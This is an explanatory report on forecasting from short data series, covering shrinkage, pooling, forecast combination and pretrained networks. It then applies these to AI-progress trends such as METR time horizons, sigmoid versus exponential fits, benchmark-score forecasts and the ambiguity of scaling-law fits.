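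Sample size may not explain all of the improvement. The sample passed 40 quarters in mid-2013, so the later rounds covered the calmer years after the financial and debt crises, while earlier rounds covered the crises themselves. Guth also chose the models' settings using samples of 41 to 52 quarters and applied them in every round, which a forecaster with four quarters of data could not have done. Successive rounds also share 11 of their 12 forecast quarters, so the 49 rounds provide far fewer than 49 independent results. The good performance of flexible models with four observations is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

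### Shrinkage and priors

A forecaster can keep an extra parameter but pull its estimate towards zero. Suppose the forecaster in the six-point example always uses half the estimated bend. This cuts the variance that the bend adds to the year-nine forecast from 20s² to 5s². It also leaves out half of any true bend, so the squared bias is a quarter of the line's. The table compares the expected squared error, in units of s², with that of the earlier strategies.

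| True bend, in standard errors | Always line | Always quadratic | Choose by 16% test | Half the estimated bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 23 | 14 | 8 |
| 1 | 23 | 23 | 27 | 13 |
| 2 | 83 | 23 | 36 | 28 |
| 3 | 183 | 23 | 28 | 53 |

Halving the estimated bend does better than choosing a model by a test unless the true bend is large. Halving helps most near the break-even point.

How much to shrink an estimate depends on the prior, which describes how plausible each value of a parameter is before the forecaster sees the data. If the bends of similar technologies are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation equal to the estimate's standard error, the best forecast uses half the estimated bend. If their standard deviation is twice the standard error, the best forecast uses four fifths of it. The forecaster needs outside evidence to set the prior, and a prior that is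 too narrow will suppress a real bend.

Trend damping applies the same idea to extrapolation. If a log cost has been falling by 0.30 a year, a damping factor of 0.9 reduces the next three annual falls to 0.27, 0.24 and 0.22. Green and Armstrong report that neural-network forecasts in M3 were 3.4% less accurate than those of a damped-trend method.

### Pooling across series

Related series can provide information that a single short record lacks. In the cost example, the standard error of the quadratic's c is 0.020. Pooling twelve such technologies that share the same c and have independent noise reduces it to 0.020/√12, or 0.006. A bend much too weak to estimate from one technology may then be worth including for all of them. Shared shocks reduce the benefit: if the noise in each pair of technologies has a correlation of 0.2, the standard error falls only to 0.010.

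A forecaster can estimate parameters separately for each series and shrink them towards the group average, with more shrinkage for shorter records. Full pooling uses the same parameter value for every series, as Farmer and Lafond did with a single θ for all technologies.

Makridakis and colleagues say that essentially all of the top 50 entries in M5 were trained on many series at once. The winner trained separate models for each store, each product category within a store and each department within a store. The series in the narrower groups were more alike, but there was less data to train on. In M4, Smyl's method fitted its smoothing part to each series separately and trained its neural network on many series.

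Pooling does not help if the group is badly chosen. A forecaster who adds mature technologies to a group of new ones may shrink the estimate of a real decline towards zero. This is worth checking by hindcasting the pooled model on series left out of the fit.

### Averaging and the equal-weights puzzle

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations. The three best entries in M5 all averaged several models with equal weights.

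Combining forecasts with weights estimated from past errors is often less accurate than weighting them equally. Forecasters call this the equal-weights or forecast-combination puzzle, because estimated weights should in theory do better by accounting for differences in accuracy. Green and Armstrong conclude from an earlier review of 209 studies that complex weighting schemes are not reliably more accurate than simple averages.

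The break-even rule explains much of the puzzle, because an estimated weight is another parameter. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have error variances of 1 and 0.8, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on the more accurate forecast is 0.61, which gives a squared error of 0.663. Equal weights give 0.674, only 1.7% more. If the forecaster estimates the weight from P independent past forecasts with normal errors, the expected squared error exceeds the best possible value by a share of

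1/(P − 2)

With ten past forecasts, estimating the weight increases the error by 12.5%, much more than using equal weights does. Estimating the weight is more accurate than using equal weights only with more than about 62 past forecasts.

The result changes if one forecast adds little to the other. With a correlation of 0.9, the best combination relies almost entirely on the more accurate forecast. Equal weights then increase the error by 6.6%, and estimating the weights gives better results after about 17 forecasts. Equal weighting is therefore a good default for forecasts of similar quality, but a forecaster should first drop any that are clearly poor.

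Equal weights can also help within a regression. Green and Armstrong describe a study of nine established models of US presidential elections, in which giving each model's variables equal weights reduced errors by 5%. A model with equal weights on all 27 variables had errors 48% lower than the typical original model. It used more information than any of the original models without estimating 27 separate effects.

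Guth seems to have found the opposite. Averaging the eight best default-risk models with equal weights gave an error of 0.20, while weights based on their past errors and the correlations between them gave 0.12. But in describing the combinations, Guth mentions no separate sample for estimating the weights. The method also broke down with all 22 models, as it would if the weights came from the 12 errors in each round. Eight weights that sum to one have seven free parameters. Even if equal weights were truly best, fitting seven parameters to 12 independent errors and then scoring the same errors would reduce the typical error by about 35%. That is close to the reported fall of 40%, so much of the gain may be overfitting.

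### Pretrained networks

A pretrained network learns from many other series how to forecast before it is applied to the short record. It may have millions of parameters, but the forecaster estimates none of them from that record, so the usual comparison between n and the number of parameters no longer applies. The forecast still responds to noise in the observations, and one can measure this estimation variance by changing the data slightly.

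Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, built a prior-data fitted network for curves that show how an AI model's performance changes with the amount of training data or another input. They generated 1.6 million artificial curves, including smooth declines, declines with up to three breaks, and curves that fall, rise and fall again. They hid the later part of each curve and trained the network to predict a probability distribution for it. Given a real curve, the trained network produces a forecast in one pass. The artificial curves act as a prior, and the network approximates the forecast that Bayes' rule would give under that prior.

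Lee and colleagues compared this network with several fitted formulas and an earlier network pretrained on learning curves, which track a model's improvement during training. The table shows the typical error on four sets of real curves.

| Method | 72 image curves | 24 language curves of seven points | 192 other language curves | 16 curves with a temporary rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 8.2% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 11.4% |
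| Power law with a flat start | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| Power law with breaks | 4.1% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Earlier pretrained network | 4.3% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 7.1% |
| New pretrained network | 2.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |

The seven-point curves are the most relevant to short records. The new network beat every fitted formula on them, though its lead over the power law with breaks was small. That formula is the most flexible of the three and can be unreliable when fitted to one curve at a time, as its 10% error on the 192 language curves shows. Lee and colleagues report how much the network's results varied between three training runs, but this does not show how much the results would vary with other curves.

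At least one fitted formula was more accurate than the network on curves for machine translation, language modelling and BIG-bench, a set of language tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that the translation and language-modelling curves were so simple that the unusual shapes in the prior made the network's predictions worse. Their experiments support this, since adding curves with a temporary rise to the training data increased the error on the language curves from 1.5% to 1.9%, although it reduced the error on real curves with such a rise from 5.1% to 3.3%. A mismatched prior can do much more harm. The earlier network was off by about 12% on the language-modelling curves, which one fitted formula predicted to within 0.1%.

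The network also gives a range for each forecast, which is useful when there are few observations. Lee and colleagues scored the predicted distributions by the probability they assigned to the actual outcomes. On average, the new network scored higher than Bayesian versions of the fitted formulas for both the image and the language curves, and it kept this advantage with different numbers of observations.

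The network trains on artificial curves, so it has not seen the test curves. But Lee and colleagues designed the prior with known curve shapes in mind and compared versions of it on the same test sets, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

Leakage is a greater danger for time-series foundation models, which are general forecasting networks pretrained on large collections of real series. A test series may be in the training data. Even if it is not, other series from the same years may reveal a shared shock, such as a recession. A hindcast from 2007 is not a genuine forecast if the network has learned from 2008 data. The safest test uses outcomes from after the training data ends and includes a simple benchmark, such as a forecast of no change.

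## Do simple or flexible curves better forecast AI progress?

Forecasters of AI progress also work with short data series. Only a few models a year set a new record on any one test, and the best models soon score so high that the test no longer separates them. Forecasters have used the same dozen or so data points to predict steady doubling, ever faster growth or an early plateau, depending on the curve they chose.

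### METR's exponential trend

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models, publishes the most widely discussed of these records. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take humans between one second and 30 hours. For each model, they fitted the curve

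probability of success = σ[β(log h − log t)]

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When t equals h, the probability is one half.

They then fitted a straight line to the log horizons of 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. This is the same two-parameter form as Moore's law for technology costs. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to under two hours for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. If the trend continued, horizons would reach a month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

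An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, has a third parameter for the level at which growth stops. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR did not use one. Growth had shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown in the data, small changes in the measurements can produce wildly different ceilings. The algebra shows why. Let d be the release date and write the sigmoid as

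h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where γ is the ceiling. Long before the ceiling, σ(x) is close to eˣ, so h is close to γe^(δ₂) × e^(δ₁d). Early data can determine the growth rate δ₁ and the product γe^(δ₂), but not γ itself. Doubling the ceiling and halving e^(δ₂) gives nearly the same curve.

### A sigmoid that fitted better

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted this sigmoid to 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The sigmoid's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

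These errors don't show which curve forecasts better, because they are in-sample and the sigmoid has an extra parameter. The curves also minimise different losses, so, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, they are not directly comparable. METR's line minimises squared errors in the log horizon, so predicting half the true horizon adds the same amount to the total for every model. The sigmoid minimises squared errors in minutes, so predicting half of GPT-5's 137-minute horizon adds about 4,700, while predicting half of GPT-2's adds 0.0003. Scoring both curves by squared errors in minutes therefore favours the sigmoid.

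Another result in the paper shows how much the loss function matters. Ge and colleagues fitted a larger model that multiplies two exponential curves, one for an AI system's basic abilities and one for its reasoning. It includes METR's exponential as a special case, so it would fit at least as well if both minimised the same loss. But its mean squared error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve, because they estimated it from success rates on individual tasks rather than by minimising that error.

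The direction of the exponential's errors also matters. The discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for three of the models. The next table compares them with a horizon that starts at GPT-2's 2 seconds in February 2019 and doubles every 207 days.

| Model | Release | Measured horizon | 207-day trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 63 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 110 minutes | 83 minutes |
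| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 92 minutes |

These three gaps account for about 70% of the exponential's squared error, so the exponential fitted worse mainly because recent models were above its curve. The sigmoid could rise more steeply to reach them, but its formula then required growth to level off.

When Ge and colleagues used sigmoids in their larger model, the curve for basic abilities had its inflection point in November 2024 and the curve for reasoning had its own in June 2026. The plain sigmoid's inflection point was a year earlier than the one for reasoning. They argue that growth can look exponential as long as new technologies keep replacing those that have levelled off, and that exponential growth would end if the breakthroughs stopped. The argument is reasonable, but a curve fitted to past horizons cannot show when breakthroughs will stop. Ge and colleagues say they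 wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible.

### How both curves did on later models

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. The fitted curve's inflection point is June 6, 2025, when its value should have been roughly 100 minutes, between the horizons of o3 and Grok 4. That implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

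The next two record models exceeded it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The last column of the table keeps the 207-day doubling time but starts from the previous record in these data instead of from 2019.

| Model | Measured horizon | Sigmoid | 207-day trend from 2019 | 207-day trend from previous record |
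|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours | at most 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | at most 3.3 | 2.8 | 6.4 |

All the forecasts were too low. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its lower end is above the sigmoid's ceiling. But the trend from 2019 did no better on these two models. Its forecast for Opus 4.6 was too low by a factor of more than four. Starting the forecast from the previous record reduced the error to a factor of 1.9 without adding a parameter. Farmer and Lafond's criticism of fitted lines for technology costs applies here, although two forecasts are very little evidence.

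The gap between the sigmoid and the exponential grows over time. The 207-day trend passes 3.3 hours in late March 2026 and keeps rising, while the sigmoid can never exceed that level. The exponential's forecasts for later models are therefore much less wrong, though still too low. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The 207-day trend would not reach 16 hours until July 2027.

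Since then, the outcomes have been too uncertain to score the curves precisely. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly from information that Anthropic had shared. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Forecasters can still reject a curve that levels off at three hours, but they cannot easily choose between curves that predict 40 and 80 hours.

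### How reliable are the horizons?

The horizons used to score these forecasts are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

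The doubling time is more stable because a shared error adds the same amount to every log horizon, which shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR's stronger human testers did the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it. Earlier in 2026, METR had re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new horizons were within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026).

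A flexible curve does help with one part of measuring time horizons. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the log of the time humans take to do it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the line with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The new estimates predicted held-out results better in cross-validation. The spline is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI.

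A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If AI improved at a constant rate, the horizon would grow quickly while models passed through this easier range, then more slowly. Models from o3 onward are already beyond that range, so their fast growth is hard to attribute to the scale. The spline had enough data to estimate its extra parameters because it was fitted to thousands of model-task pairs, whereas a trend over time has only one observation per model.

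### Has growth sped up?

Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006) and that progress might have accelerated in 2024. Using only models from 2024, they estimated a doubling time of 143 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025, compared with 210 historically. Because a single year includes so few record models, the two estimates for 2024 differ by 42 days, nearly as much as the apparent speed-up from 2024 to 2025. A later estimate was tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

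The choice of growth rate makes a large difference within a year. A horizon of five hours in late November 2025 would grow by the end of 2026 to 19 hours with a doubling time of 207 days, 39 hours with 135 days and about 63 hours with 3.6 months.

In January 2026, Cotra had to choose between the long-run growth rate and a faster recent one. The long-run rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours to allow for the possible speed-up, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called these forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Staying close to the simple trend was defensible because the change in slope was poorly estimated, but the change was real and the forecast was soon out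 of date.

Forecasters can also assume too much acceleration. In the thread by tdo, a commenter noted that one curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, showed the horizon for 80% success reaching four hours by the end of that year. In August, GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Horizons for 80% success are usually a sixth to a quarter as long as those for 50%, which would put Opus 4.5 at about 50 to 75 minutes. On that estimate, the curve was at least three times too high in 2025, when the simple exponential was too low.

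### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares curves by their forecasts instead of their fit. It uses four measures of progress: METR's horizon on a log scale, an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The next table lists the curves, with t for time in years.

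| Curve | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | 2 |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | a + bt for each group | 4 |
| Line with at most one break | a + bt, with a possible change of slope | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | 4 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | 3 |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

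Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. The curves in this comparison were fitted to the logarithms of METR's horizons, so the straight line is METR's exponential trend, and the exponential curve describes growth whose rate increases over time. The hyperbola goes to infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI hindcast all eight curves with expanding windows, starting with just enough data to give each curve at least four or five points. It chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the six months after each window. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on three of the four measures. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line did best, though WeirdML has only about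 a year of data from before reasoning models.

This is better evidence than an in-sample fit, and here a curve with four parameters beat one with two. The growth rate doubled or tripled, which was a large enough change to justify the extra parameters. The analyst also used outside information for the four-parameter curve, dividing the AI models by how they worked, and so did not have to estimate the date of the break from the data.

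But the hindcasts of METR's horizon start in January 2024, eight months before o1-preview, when forecasters had no reasoning models to fit a line to. Epoch AI also chose to separate reasoning models from the others after seeing that they had mattered. The result is therefore better as an explanation of the past speed-up than as evidence that someone in early 2024 should have used two lines. It supports using the reasoning line for the next forecast, as long as methods don't change in a similar way before then.

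Epoch AI checked how stable each ranking was by leaving out one observation at a time, or one block of a longer daily series, rather than using a formal test. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. With fewer than 20 observations, beating the winner in one trial is enough. Several other accelerating curves also performed well on each measure, so Epoch AI concludes that the data do not determine a precise growth rate. The conclusions held when it prepared the data in four different ways, but these versions reuse the same models and are not independent confirmations. The three measures that sped up also mostly cover the same fields, programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training.

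None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the comparison does not settle the dispute about a plateau. Epoch AI also constrained the log-augmented line, the quadratic, the power law, the exponential and the hyperbola so that they could not slow down. Only the curves made of separate or broken lines could have shown slower growth.

### Forecasting benchmark scores in two steps

Unlike time horizons, benchmark scores usually have a known ceiling of 100%. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of forecasting these scores, using 38 language models and six benchmarks. The two direct methods fitted a sigmoid to the score as a function of either a model's release date or the computation used to train it.

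The other four methods first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted that measure into a score with a sigmoid. One measure was an Elo rating, based on users' choices between pairs of answers. The other, PC-1, was the weighted combination of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models.

Pimpale and colleagues divided the models into four groups by release date and used the earlier groups to forecast each later one. They scored only frontier models, those that no earlier or smaller model had beaten. The next table shows the typical errors, on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1.

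| Method | From release date | From training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The best method goes from the release date to PC-1 to the benchmark. It seems more flexible than the direct one because it has four parameters instead of two. But let the first step be c × date + k and the second σ(e × ability + f). Combining them gives

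score = σ[ec × date + (ek + f)]

This is again a sigmoid in the date with one slope and one intercept, so the two-step method fits the same family of curves as the direct method. The direct method estimates the curve using only frontier scores on the benchmark in question, while the second step of the two-step method uses all available models, and PC-1 combines several benchmarks. The gain, if real, comes from using more data, much as pooling helps with short series.

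Going from 0.125 to 0.082 reduces mean squared error by 57%. Detecting a 50% reduction would typically take 28 to 63 independent forecasts, according to the sample-size formula. This comparison had only three test groups with few frontier models in each, and one model's six scores are far from independent. Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are noisy and do not test whether the gap is statistically significant. Luck probably also lowered the error of the best of the six methods. The method that used training computation to predict Elo, and then Elo to predict scores, did poorly, which shows that an intermediate step can make forecasts worse.

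They then used the release date and Elo to forecast results on three tests of AI agents. This was the second-best method, but they preferred Elo because ratings were available for almost all frontier models. The table gives the forecasts for January 2026, with a simple set-up and with the best publicly known one.

| Test | Simple set-up | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
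| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | – |

According to a comment in tdo's thread, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 64% in April 2025 and 75% around the release of GPT-5 in August. To reach the forecast of 87%, the failure rate had to fall from 25% to 13% in the remaining five months. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they ignored the growing use of computation while a model answers, but the August score gave no sign that the forecast for this benchmark was too low.

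### Scaling laws and the missing floor

A scaling law predicts how accurate a model will be from the resources used to train it. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extrapolate to a model that may cost hundreds of times as much. Loss here means the model's average prediction error on text, not the penalty for a bad forecast. The standard Chinchilla formula has five parameters:

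L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the AI model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. A formula with eight parameters did better than this one on most data sets in Bryant and Liu's comparison.

To see when a floor is worth estimating, suppose the true loss for a single resource x is L = 1.5 + 1.5x^(−0.1), where the constant 1.5 is the floor. A developer makes five runs at x = 1, 3.2, 10, 32 and 100, and wants to predict the loss at x = 30,000, 300 times the largest run. A power law without a floor has only two parameters. If the five losses are measured without noise, the fitted curve is within 0.01 of each, but at x = 30,000 it predicts 1.89 when the true loss is 2.03.

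The three-parameter law has no such bias but much more estimation variance. To a first approximation, noise in the five losses with a standard deviation of s produces an error of 7.8s in its forecast, compared with 1.6s for the power law. With s = 0.01, the typical error is 0.08 for the three-parameter law and 0.14 for the power law. With s = 0.02, it is 0.16 for the three-parameter law and still 0.14 for the power law. The two are equally accurate when s is about 0.018, which is less than 1% of the measured losses, and with more noise than that the developer would do better to leave the floor out.

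Fitting a formula that has a floor or ceiling produces an estimate of that limit even when the data contain no evidence of one. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) estimate how well the best possible instructions to a language model would work by extrapolating a curve that levels off. They note in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* that their formulas build in this levelling-off, so the method does not test whether it occurs.

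### Many fits for the same runs

Even after a developer chooses the form of the law, very different parameter values may fit the same runs. The next table compares the law above with a second one, L = 1.8 + 1.203x^(−0.1322).

| Resource x | First law | Second law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.003 |
| 10 | 2.691 | 2.687 |
| 100 | 2.446 | 2.454 |
| 30,000 | 2.035 | 2.108 |

The two laws' predicted losses differ by at most 0.008 across the five runs. But the first reaches a loss of 2.0 when x is about 59,000, and the second when x is about 780,000, or 13 times as much. The second can never reach 1.7, because its floor is 1.8.

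In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found gaps of this size and larger in real data. They fitted the five-parameter formula to four published sets of training runs. The usual procedure tries many starting values, improves each one step by step, and keeps the best result. They then searched for other parameter values that fitted the same runs at least as well as that result. At 300 times the largest training run, the most and least optimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss. A more thorough search could only have widened these ranges.

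Part of the ambiguity comes from poor optimisation. With about the usual number of starting values, the fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. More starting values usually narrowed the range of forecasts. But a perfect search would not remove the ambiguity. In an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still differed by a factor of 75 in the computation they implied.

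A margin of 1% is also narrower than ordinary statistical uncertainty. With 30 runs and five parameters fitted by least squares, a standard 95% interval for one quantity includes fits whose sum of squared errors is up to about 17% above the minimum. The range of forecasts compatible with the data may therefore be even wider, though the 17% figure is only a rough guide because scaling laws are typically fitted with a loss that gives outliers less weight.

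Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting this range instead of a single curve. Their algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes and calculates a lower limit on the fitting error in each. It discards a box if even that limit is too high, and divides the others further. The remaining boxes contain every fit close to the best, so the highest and lowest forecasts among them bound what the formula can predict. The bounds hold only for that formula and the chosen range of parameter values, so they do not include the error from using the wrong formula, such as a power law that misses a change in how models are trained.
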